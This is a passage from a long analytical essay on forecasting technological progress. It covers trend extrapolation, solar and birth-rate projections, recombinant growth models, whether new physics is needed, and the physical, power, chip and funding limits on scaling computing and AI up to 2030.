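The rule doesn't determine which starting date is right, because that depends on what counts as the same trend. What counts as an ending is also ambiguous. Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend changes shape, so his 22% includes the possibility that AI progress speeds up. People also don't examine trends at random moments, the way they might come across a geyser. They often notice a trend when its growth has become dramatic, which may be late in its life.

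### Solar power and birth rates

Alexander developed the rule in reply to people who expect AI progress to level off soon, and he lists cases in which forecasters predicted a slowdown too early. In one, a study from the Wharton business school gave a curve for AI progress, and the next model exceeded it. Another involves official projections of solar power, which he attributes to a "World Energy Organization" but which come from the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

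The record supports his criticism. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a well-known chart by Auke Hoekstra, which shows that the IEA's main scenario, in edition after edition, kept yearly installations at about their current level. When installations grew, the agency raised the starting point but left the rest of the projection much the same. According to DW, the 2010 edition implied about 85 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity by 2017, which was 315 GW too low. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the 2018 edition projected that yearly installations would fall to 90 GW by 2035. By the IEA's count, yearly installations reached 634 GW in 2025.

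Cost projections had the same bias. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast costs would fall in the decade to 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Although the projections came from scenarios not meant as forecasts, those scenarios already assumed ambitious climate policies and rapid innovation.

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, shows how a standard statistical method can produce such errors. He simulated S-curves with a known ceiling and fitted new curves to their early parts. When growth had reached 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of its true height, and the median estimate of the midpoint was seven years ahead instead of ten. The bias lasted until growth had reached 30–40% of the ceiling.

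Solar growth has faltered since Alexander wrote that it continued at the same rate every year. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects installations to fall by 14% in 2026, to 547 GW. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from the 649 GW it expected in August. Both blame China, which now makes solar producers sell at much lower market prices. BloombergNEF adds that several large markets are approaching saturation. The IEA calls this the first fall in more than a decade, but *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (Power Technology, 2026) reports that, by another firm's count, it is the first since 2018.

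The IEA expects installations to recover to 632 GW in 2030, no more than in 2025. Its record is a reason to doubt another flat projection, but people who extrapolated solar growth have also made large errors. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond noted that the trend would bring solar to 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, and warned that production strays from an exponential trend more than costs do. The roughly 2,400 GW installed by the end of 2025, running at a seventh of full power on average, would supply less than 4% of the useful energy the world consumes. Wagenvoort's correction for early bias may also have overshot. It put solar capacity at about 9,000 GW in 2030, which would now require installing about 1,300 GW a year, twice the 2025 record. He offered the figure to demonstrate the method, not as a definitive forecast.

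Alexander's other example is birth rates. He shows a chart in which the United Nations repeatedly projected that a falling birth rate would level off, while the actual rate kept falling. He adds that South Korea's rate may finally have flattened last year, but that Colombia's and Chile's are still declining.

Alexander chose these cases because they are famous mistakes, so they show that experts can expect a slowdown too soon, but not how often they do. The IEA did better at projecting total energy demand. According to pv magazine, a review of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 found those projections largely accurate.

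### Causes and alternative histories

A trend is weaker evidence when its cause is unknown, because nobody can tell whether the cause will persist. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is the best way to forecast it, and recommends his rule only for people without that knowledge. Knowing the cause can change a forecast by years. The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At a 50% success rate, it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that growth in computing power drove this. If that growth slows as OpenAI's own projections imply, the paper forecasts that systems able to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time will arrive seven years later than the plain trend suggests.

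In *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (2012), the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to test a trend whose cause is unknown. The forecaster looks for plausible alternative histories in which either the trend or the outcome changes, but not both. If such histories are easy to find, the trend is a poor guide to the outcome.

Armstrong first applied this test to Hanson, who predicts a new burst of economic growth from the timing of earlier ones. Those bursts followed the start of hunting, farming and industry, and Hanson thinks the next will probably come from copies of human brains running on computers. A different climate could have delayed farming by thousands of years without making brains any harder to copy. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easy to preserve and slice, and scientists might have copied them by the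 1970s, but Hanson's formula would have given the same date. Armstrong thinks Kurzweil's long curve also fails this test, because asteroids or shifting continents could have changed the pace of evolution.

He found Moore's law much harder to disrupt. Intel might have gone bankrupt early, or engineers might have thought of some chip design sooner, but it isn't clear that either would have stopped the doublings. The doublings had also continued through large changes in technology and in what people used computers for.

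Readers of Armstrong's post raised good objections to his test. One noted that an industrial revolution in ancient Greece would have shortened the gap after farming from about 12,000 years to 10,000, which might move Hanson's forecast by only a decade. Another thought Moore's law looked sturdier simply because it had about 25 doublings behind it, while Hanson had about four periods of growth. Armstrong himself called the test informal and subjective. A trend can also do well on it because we don't know what would have disrupted the trend. Armstrong admitted that some trivial change might have derailed Moore's law, but nobody knew which. AI time horizons would probably do less well than Moore's law if they depend on computing power, since it is easy to imagine a history in which investors spent less on AI.

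### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Even a reliable trend covers only what people have measured. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation works well for tasks AI already does with some competence. But he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it cannot yet do, for which there is no useful trend.

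Past forecasters often assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI they knew. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued that computers could perform a task only if programmers could write rules for every contingency. Systems that learned from examples soon proved them wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do. He did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, all of which had become central to AI by 2025.

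Erdil finds the same mistake in Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from studies suggesting that language models could affect 20% of work and that automating 23% of that work, or 4.6% of all work, would be profitable. He then assumed AI would cut the cost of this work by about 15%. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better language models, but not for whatever AI can do in ten years.

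He prefers to start from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do these tasks. He estimates that evolution needed at most 10^45 calculations to find the brain's way of learning, while AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total. He assumes that success is equally likely at each remaining power of ten, and that developers will multiply their total by about 1,000 by 2030. Starting from 10^30, that covers three of the 15 remaining powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to allow for mistakes in the model, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse method of learning by using more computing power.

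The 10% figure depends heavily on treating every power of ten as equally likely, and no past record can test that assumption. Erdil also relies partly on extrapolation, since his thousandfold increase by 2030 assumes that the growth in computing power will continue.

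## Whether technological progress needs new laws of physics

Running out of new laws of physics that engineers can use would slow technology only if technology relied on a steady supply of them. Ricón, who thinks the supply has probably ended, points out on Nintil that engineers kept improving purely mechanical devices long after modern physics arrived, and that neither the printing press nor mass production came directly from a discovery in physics.

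### From physical law to working device

Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. Physicists completed thermodynamics in the decades that followed.

With radio, the theory came before the technology. James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism in 1865, Heinrich Hertz produced and detected radio waves between 1886 and 1888, and Guglielmo Marconi was sending messages with them by 1897.

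The transistor also came after the theory behind it, quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out in 1925 and 1926. According to the Computer History Museum's *1931*, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli was still dismissing semiconductors as "a filthy mess" in 1931, the year Alan Wilson used quantum mechanics to explain their basic properties. After the Second World War, Bell Laboratories set up a research group on solids. Bardeen, one of the transistor's inventors, gives much of the credit to the research director M. J. Kelly, who believed that quantum mechanics could help make better materials. The group demonstrated a transistor in December 1947.

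The laser took longer to develop. *Einstein Predicts Stimulated Emission* (APS News, 2005) traces it to a 1917 paper in which Einstein showed that light can prompt an atom to emit more light of the same kind. Theodore Maiman built a laser from a ruby crystal in 1960, according to Physics World's *A century ago Einstein sparked the notion of the laser*.

| Technology | Physics behind it | First working version | Delay |
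|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Thermodynamics, from 1824 | 1712 | None: the engine came 112 years earlier |
| Radio | Maxwell's electromagnetism, 1865 | 1890s | About 30 years |
| Nuclear reactor | Discovery of the neutron, 1932 | 1942 | 10 years |
| Transistor | Quantum mechanics, 1925–26 | 1947 | About 21 years |
| Laser | Stimulated emission, 1917 | 1960 | 43 years |

Even the steam engine drew partly on science. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, distinguishes knowing that something works from knowing why. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (Enflo and Hassler, 2025), the prize committee's summary for general readers, reports his view that inventors before the Industrial Revolution mostly knew only that things worked. Their inventions, such as the windmill and the printing press, had no noticeable effect on long-run growth. Growth became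 continuous once inventors and scientists began to learn from each other. New insights into air pressure and vacuums, for example, helped engineers improve the steam engine.

Mokyr's history gives weak support to critics who might argue that growth will stop when there is nothing left to explain, because few of the explanations he has in mind are fundamental laws. Steelmakers did better once they understood that oxygen removes carbon from molten iron. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that handwashing saved mothers' lives, and he might have persuaded his colleagues sooner if he had known about bacteria. Chemists and biologists provide this kind of knowledge, and they can keep doing so even if physicists have found all the useful laws.

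### Technology since 1970

Nobody appears to have measured how much of the progress since 1970 used physics discovered after 1970. If physics means fundamental laws, particles and forces, probably almost none of it did. A smartphone uses a type of transistor that dates from 1959, radio waves that Maxwell predicted, and navigation satellites whose clocks need corrections from relativity. In his essay for MIT Physics, Wilczek explains that research on the foundations of physics used to have practical benefits, but that the foundations now seem more than adequate for the work of engineers, chemists and biologists.

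Technological progress depends more on new physics if that includes newly discovered effects in materials. In 1988 physicists discovered giant magnetoresistance, in which a magnetic field greatly changes the electrical resistance of a stack of very thin metal layers. Less than ten years later, IBM was using it to read data from hard disks. The effect follows from quantum mechanics, so it required no new law of physics.

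If technological progress needed new laws of physics, a slowdown should have begun by now, even allowing for the time it takes to apply old discoveries. The delays in the table were between 10 and 43 years, and satellite navigation came 63 years after general relativity. The pion, Carroll's candidate for the last useful particle, was discovered 79 years ago. Enflo and Hassler note that economic growth has fallen in recent decades, but the explanation they mention is that a few companies have become too dominant.

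### More arrangements than anyone can try

Known laws permit far more arrangements of matter than anyone has tried. Proteins are a good example. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which living things use 20 standard kinds. A chain of 100 has 20 possibilities at each position, so the number of different chains is

20^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^130

The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. A trillion protein tests per second for each atom since the Big Bang would have covered less than a billionth of a billionth of the possible proteins 100 amino acids long. Many natural proteins are several times longer, so they have even more possible sequences.

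In *Contemplating the End of Physics*, Dijkgraaf is optimistic mainly because he thinks that nature has produced only a tiny fraction of all possible molecules, materials and organisms, and that scientists can now explore the rest in laboratories much faster than evolution did. He argues that knowing the fundamental laws is not enough, just as learning the rules of chess does not make anyone a grandmaster.

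Simple combinations can also go unnoticed for a long time. Schwichtenberg points out in *There is still plenty of low-hanging fruit in science* that people had wheels for thousands of years before anyone put them on luggage. He adds that each discovery opens new areas to explore, as quantum mechanics did in computing and cryptography.

Patents provide some evidence that inventors mainly combine existing technologies. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues studied US patents from 1790 to 2010 in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014). The patent office labels each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new, such as the use of certain superconductors in measuring instruments. In the nineteenth century nearly half of all patents had only one code, but the share has since fallen to about 12%. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, while new combinations appeared at a steady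 rate of about six for every ten patents.

The count gives every code equal weight, but a few new building blocks can have a disproportionately large effect. By the late nineteenth century, inventors had used about 150,000 of today's 161,000 codes. The remaining 7% must include the codes for transistors, lasers and nuclear reactors.

### Weitzman's model of recombination

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) turned this view of invention into a model of economic growth. In the model, researchers pair existing ideas, and some pairs yield a useful new idea, which they can pair with all the others. Thomas Edison worked somewhat like this when he tried thousands of materials as filaments for his light bulb. Once he had a bulb, other inventors could combine it with a desk stand or a car.

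*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay by the economist Matt Clancy, works through an example. It starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of all pairs are useful. A set of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and in each round researchers test every pair that they have not tried before:

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
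| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million |

Growth is slow for several rounds and then explodes. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar model to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people have combined and modified goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and a sudden takeoff was certain to come eventually. But income per person in the richest countries has grown at a fairly steady rate for the past century, whereas a simple combination model would predict ever faster growth.

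Weitzman solves this by assuming that testing ideas costs money. If each test costs $1 million, round 6 costs about $1.6 trillion, less than a tenth of what the US economy produced in 2020. Round 7 would cost $153 trillion, about seven times that output. From then on, the number of possible ideas no longer matters, and growth depends on how much people can spend on research. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is the ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

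Growth in this model stays steady only if the share of useful combinations stays constant. Growth can stop if useful combinations become much harder to find, or accelerate without limit if they become easier to find. The model does not determine which will happen.

### Worthless combinations and the cost of searching

When the economist Paul Romer presented calculations like these at a seminar, his colleague George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) tells the story and tries to answer the objection. He assumes that combinations vary in quality, that very good ones are extremely rare, and that people use only the best one they have found.

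Clancy illustrates how quickly improvement then becomes difficult. If quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, researchers need two attempts on average to beat a quality of 0 and about six to beat a quality of 1. To beat a quality of 5, they need more than three million.

The number of possible combinations also grows explosively. A recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, so there are K = 2^N recipes. For one common type of distribution, the exponential, the quality of the best recipe is approximately

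Z = (log K)/θ = (N log 2)/θ

where θ measures how rare good recipes are. Doubling the number of ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, quality also grows by 2% a year, because the explosion of possibilities offsets the explosive difficulty of improving on the best one.

For this to work, researchers must be able to find the best recipe without using resources to test every one. With only 266 ingredients, there are about as many possible recipes as atoms in the observable universe. Clancy notes that if every test used real resources, progress in Jones's model would slow. He also describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which researchers become less able to search as the possibilities multiply, so progress slows but never stops. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl think AI could help with the search for a time, but that there would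 eventually be too many possibilities for any computer to search.

Proteins show why both the optimists and their critics have a point. If only one chain in 10^50 did anything useful, there would still be about 10^80 useful chains, but finding one by random trial would take about 10^50 attempts. Evolution avoided most of this search by modifying proteins that already worked. Chemists similarly look for drugs by varying and recombining known structures, as Teng describes.

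The evidence on whether inventors are running out of good combinations is mixed. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, found that US patents have made fewer and fewer new connections between technologies since the 1950s. He warns that inventors can run out of ideas if they do not keep discovering new connections. This decline is compatible with the steady rate that Youn and colleagues found, because a patent can combine three technologies for the first time even if inventors have already paired each with the other two. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) calls the evidence for the recombination view limited and often inconclusive. The vast number of possible inventions therefore allows continued progress but gives little indication of its speed.

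### Brains and whales as proof of possibility

Living things provide more specific evidence about what known physics allows. If the human brain contains nothing beyond the particles and forces of the Core Theory, as Carroll argues, then those are enough for human-level intelligence running on about 20 watts. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, and naked mole-rats live about ten times as long as mice of similar size, so slow ageing in a mammal doesn't need new physics either.

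In *How Physics Will Change—and Change the World—in 100 Years*, Wilczek uses the brain as a model for future computers. Most chips are essentially flat, are made in extremely clean factories and cannot repair themselves. Brains are three-dimensional, grow in messy conditions and can work around injuries. Wilczek sees no clear barrier to computers with these properties and expects engineers to build them within a century.

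Engineers can have an existing example of something without knowing how to build a similar thing or how long it will take. Birds flew for many millions of years before people built an aeroplane. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, and physicists had worked out the main reactions by the end of the 1930s, but no commercial fusion power station is operating yet. Brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and this might have required an enormous number of different designs.

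The examples also prove less than some forecasters want. A human brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but not that a machine can far surpass it or that anyone can copy a particular mind into a computer. A whale's long life may depend on features that doctors cannot give to a human adult, and whales still grow old and die. These examples are evidence against the claim that physics forbids advanced AI or slower ageing, but forecasting when either will arrive requires other evidence.

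### Which futures need new laws

The futures that forecasters describe differ greatly in the physics they require:

| Future | New fundamental law needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | No | Human brains already produce this level of intelligence |
| Much slower ageing | No | Some mammals already age much more slowly than others |
| Mind uploading | Probably not | It should be possible if a computer can reproduce everything in the brain that matters to the mind |
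| Settling the solar system | No | People have walked on the Moon, and probes have visited every planet |
| Capturing much of the sunlight that reaches the Earth | No | Solar panels already work |
| Travelling to nearby stars below the speed of light | No | At a tenth of the speed of light, the nearest star is about 42 years away |
| Travelling faster than light | Almost certainly | An object with mass would need infinite energy even to reach the speed of light |
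| Drawing energy from an unknown source | Yes | Known sources, including fusion, already follow from known laws |

Warp drives would distort space instead of pushing a ship through it. The equations of general relativity allow some versions that travel faster than light, but these need negative energy in a form that physicists do not know how to produce and may never be able to.

Most of the main transhumanist hopes therefore don't require new laws of physics. In the same 2015 essay, Wilczek imagined giant solar collectors and machines that build other machines from raw materials with little supervision. He also hoped computers would show whether any material could support a space elevator or conduct electricity without resistance at room temperature. He expected physicists to discover new particles, but none of these technologies depends on them.

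A "no" in the table means only that the known laws of physics allow the technology. It does not account for cost. For example, a settlement on Mars could be physically possible for centuries without anyone wanting to pay for it.

### Whether anything can repeat electromagnetism

Critics can point out that discoveries in physics have opened whole families of devices at once, which is a better reply than claiming that technology will stop. Engineers used electromagnetism to build the motor, the generator, electric light and radio within a few decades, and later used quantum mechanics to build the transistor and the laser. Smaller transistors and better batteries are valuable, but they improve existing families.

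Brooks (2015) similarly argues in the New Statesman article *What is the future of physics?* that another technological leap like the one that followed Maxwell's equations will need new physics. He also doubts that anyone can predict such a leap, since lasers, electronic computers and nuclear reactors surprised everyone.

Two of Brooks's examples weaken his claim, because either could lead to a technological leap without a new law of physics. One is Wilczek's suggestion that engineers might use quarks, and the gluons that bind them together, to store energy very densely or to build something far more powerful than a laser. Wilczek calls such ideas "speculative, but not outrageously so". They would be extraordinary technologies, but physicists have had a theory of quarks and gluons since the 1970s. In the other example, researchers trap single electrons in tiny pieces of silicon and control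 them with light, which also involves only known particles.

Brooks's claim about the scale of Maxwell's achievement is better supported. Electromagnetism was so useful because electric forces hold atoms and molecules together and govern all of chemistry. The experiments that Carroll cites rule out an undiscovered force that affects ordinary matter as strongly as electromagnetism does. Dijkgraaf's designed materials might behave as if they followed new laws, but he offers no example that has changed technology as much as electricity did.

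New families of devices can still come from discoveries in other sciences or from new ways of using existing machines. Biologists worked out the structure of DNA in 1953 and were transferring genes between organisms twenty years later. The internet came from new ways of connecting computers, and today's AI from new ways of programming them. All of these technologies use electronics, but none required another law of physics.

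The critics' reply is more convincing for energy and transport. Airliners still burn kerosene in jet engines, and rockets that carry people still burn chemical fuel, whose energy per kilogram depends on the strength of chemical bonds. Physicists have known since the 1930s that nuclear fuel holds millions of times as much energy per kilogram, but engineers have yet to use it to carry people into space. A lack of new laws is therefore a greater obstacle to crossing the galaxy than to the predicted progress in AI, which depends on how much further engineers can improve computers under known laws.

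## How close computing and AI are to their limits

If Moore's law continued, computers would take about 250 years from 2000 to reach Lloyd's ultimate limit on computation, but chipmakers will reach other limits long before that. Transistors cannot be smaller than atoms, and every operation they perform gives off heat. AI companies are also limited by how many chips and how much electricity they can buy.

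### What remains of Moore's law

People use the name Moore's law for several trends that once moved together and no longer do. Tsu-Jae King Liu, who co-invented the type of transistor that most advanced chips have used, explained to Becker in *Machines of Loving Grace* which of them have ended:

| Trend | Status according to Liu |
|---|---|
| Each transistor gets cheaper | Ended: the cost has risen in the most recent generations |
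| Each transistor gets smaller | Continuing, but will slow down or stop because of physics or cost |
| The number of transistors in a package doubles about every two years | Continuing, and likely to last until about 2030 |

The last trend continues because manufacturers now stack transistors, and whole chips, on top of one another. Becker points out that stacking cannot sustain it for long, because once transistors stop shrinking, the stacks would have to double in height every two years. Gordon Moore said in 2010 that engineers had "another 10 to 20 years" before they reached a fundamental limit.

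However, Becker may place the atomic limit too close. He writes that the smallest transistors are about 0.3 nanometres across, hardly wider than a silicon atom at 0.2. That figure matches the length of one part, the gate, in a laboratory device whose other parts were much larger. Transistors in commercial chips take up far more room. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined the H100, an AI chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. The chip has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, so neighbouring transistors are about 100 nanometres apart, the width of about 500 silicon atoms.

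Transistor gates are 48 nanometres apart even in what the industry calls its 3-nanometre process. A 2022 industry roadmap projects that this distance will fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would fit about 60% more transistors into the same area. Ho and colleagues' most optimistic estimate of what is physically possible is 2.5 nanometres. If the roadmap is right, practical difficulties will nearly stop the shrinking well before transistors reach the size of atoms.

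### The energy needed for one operation

Chips can also improve by doing more with each joule of energy. Operations per joule doubled every year and a half between 1946 and 2000, and have doubled about every 2.7 years since. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the recent improvement in AI hardware at roughly 40% a year, or a doubling about every two years.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum energy for erasing information. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whichever it held. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. At a temperature T, this requires an amount of heat equal to

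E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^−21, which leaves out the factor ln 2, but their other uncertainties are much larger.)

The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, so each operation uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules. That is about 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, but a multiplication erases many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very lean circuit switches about 30 transistors to multiply two 4-bit numbers. The number of switches grows with the square of the number of bits, so multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 480. If each switch erased one bit, the H100 would use about 500,000 times the minimum energy for the multiplication.

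Ordinary chips cannot get close to that minimum. A transistor that used so little energy would make constant errors, because the random motion of heat would keep flipping it. Wires also use energy every time their voltage changes, and in modern chips they probably use more than the transistors do. Ho and colleagues therefore add two terms:

energy per operation = QN + CLNV²

Here Q is the energy of one transistor switch and N is the number of switches. Each switch charges one wire. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage. Halving the voltage would cut the energy lost in the wires by three quarters. But transistors leak more current relative to the useful signal as the voltage falls, and Ho and colleagues think practical chips cannot go below about 0.1 volts, compared with 0.7 today. The capacitance per metre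 has hardly changed since 2007.

They then repeated the calculation many times, each time drawing a random value for each quantity from a plausible range. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 on 16-bit numbers.

| | 16-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Estimated limit for ordinary chips | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| Landauer's bound, with 480 bits erased per operation | 7 × 10^17 |

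The estimated limit is about 207 times better than the H100. Improving at 40% a year, chips would take 16 years to get that much better and would reach the limit around 2038. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, which puts the date between 2033 and 2043.

The estimate covers only chips of the present kind. It excludes designs that compute with light or inside the memory, and reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy used in each switch. Landauer's bound doesn't apply to reversible operations because they erase no information. Kurzweil's argument relies on successor technologies like these, but none has yet replaced ordinary chips in AI data centres.

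The brain runs on about 20 watts, so Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second implies 10^15 per joule, about 700 times as many as the H100. But the brain's operations are probably less precise, and Ho and colleagues consider 4 bits a reasonable match. At that precision, ordinary chips could eventually become nearly five times as efficient as the brain. This comparison is rough because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several powers of ten, but it gives no reason to think chips must remain less efficient.

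### Vinding's claim about AI training

In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), Vinding cites the slowdown in hardware as evidence against explosive economic growth. The world's 500th fastest supercomputer improved exponentially until 2010, and the fastest until about 2013. Both then fell behind the trend. By the time he wrote, the 500 fastest machines combined were slower than the fastest one alone would have been if the old trend had continued.

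He accepted that AI had been an exception. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew very rapidly between 2012 and 2018, but he wrote that this growth did not appear to have continued. He also thought much of it had been unsustainable, noting that the AI company DeepMind had lost more than $1 billion in three years.

Training runs kept growing. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 10,000 times as much computing power to train as its GPT-2 (2019). That comparison exaggerates the trend, because GPT-2 was not the largest system of its day. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) puts the growth at about fourfold a year, which is still far faster than Moore's law. Vinding was right that the earlier pace had not lasted. OpenAI had calculated in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year.

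Vinding was also wrong about how much companies would pay. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The 2026 figure is nearly 50 times what DeepMind lost in the three years Vinding cited.

### Power, chips, data and money

In a 2024 report, Epoch AI examined whether the computing power used to train AI models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four constraints: electric power, chip production, training data and a "latency wall". The latency wall exists because training steps must run one after another, and each step takes a minimum time for data to pass through the model and between chips. Beyond a certain point, adding chips therefore does not make training faster.

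Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's by about as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. At fourfold growth, a 10,000-fold increase takes 6.6 years, which runs from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to late 2029. Power and chips looked like the biggest obstacles. A training run in one place might get 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and one spread across several regions 2 to 45. (A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 gigawatt.)

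Power supply has since grown quickly. By the end of 2025 the world's AI data centres could draw about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

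Epoch AI has become less worried that a shortage of power will limit AI. In April 2025 it calculated that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts if trends continued. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's view that companies could probably obtain the chips and the money but might run short of power. By December 2025 Epoch AI was arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. It had also worked out how to split a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

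Chips appear to be the first constraint in 2026. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and demand still exceeds supply. The leading companies can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI expects computing capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026. If a company started with a tenth of the world's supply and these growth rates continued, it would need the entire supply within five years.

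Electricity and money become serious obstacles towards the end of the decade. If AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, AI's electricity use must grow by about 80% a year. Starting from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, AI would need about 550 gigawatts by the end of 2030, more than the United States now uses on average. If OpenAI's spending on computing kept tripling, it would reach $4 trillion in 2030, about an eighth of the present US economy.

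Construction times may slow growth earlier. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says such projects typically take one to two years. Sites of more than a gigawatt usually take longer, and Meta's Hyperion is expected to take four or five years. Investors in such a site must commit money before they know how well the next few generations of AI will sell. OpenAI's Stargate project is planned to have more than 9 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were operating in April 2026.

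Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) judges that computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy use can all keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists a change of mood among investors, tight regulation, and a shortage of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. It also allows that growth could speed up if AI takes over much of the research.

The supply of training data is harder to measure. Nachtrieb and Smith cite an estimate that AI developers could use up all public human-written text by 2032. Developers can partly get around this limit by having AI models produce training data. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes an unusually cheap way to do this. His team gave a model a working program, picked a function at random and told the model there was a bug somewhere beyond that function. There usually wasn't one, but the model found other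 things to improve. The team then had a model write a bug report based on the changes and attempt the repair again from the report alone. They compared the two attempts line by line to decide what to keep.

This method can adapt a mid-sized model to a company's private code in a few days on one or two graphics chips. On that code, the adapted model matches or beats the larger model that produced the training data. This shows that useful training data need not come from people or even be correct, but the method requires an existing capable model to imitate.

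### Boiling the oceans in 67 years

Nachtrieb and Smith also calculate that if human energy use grew 15% a year, its waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. Like their limit on sunlight, this applies only if all energy use, not just AI's, starts growing that fast immediately.

The paper's model assumes fixed growth rates, so rising energy prices cannot slow demand in it. However, the paper lists several things that might slow demand, including higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of data. It projects that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, although its own growth rates imply the late 2050s.

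For the next few years, 15% is probably too low. If AI's electricity use grew by 80% a year, it would equal the world's present energy use by about 2037. The current pace could therefore continue for little more than a decade, even if every other user gave up its energy. Long before then, AI companies would have to outbid everyone else for energy.

### Growth without better chips

AI could keep improving even if chips reached their efficiency limit, because companies can also buy more chips, train for longer and improve their software. Most of the recent growth in computing power has come from buying more chips. Epoch AI cites forecasts that electrical power capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic will grow 2.5- to 3-fold in 2026. Combined with better chips, this would increase their computing power about fourfold. If chips stopped improving, these companies could still increase their computing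 power 2.5- to 3-fold a year for as long as they could obtain enough chips and electricity.

| Source of improvement | Approximate yearly gain |
|---|---|
| More chips and electricity at leading companies | 2.5–3 times |
| More operations per joule | 1.4 times |
| Better training methods for language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |

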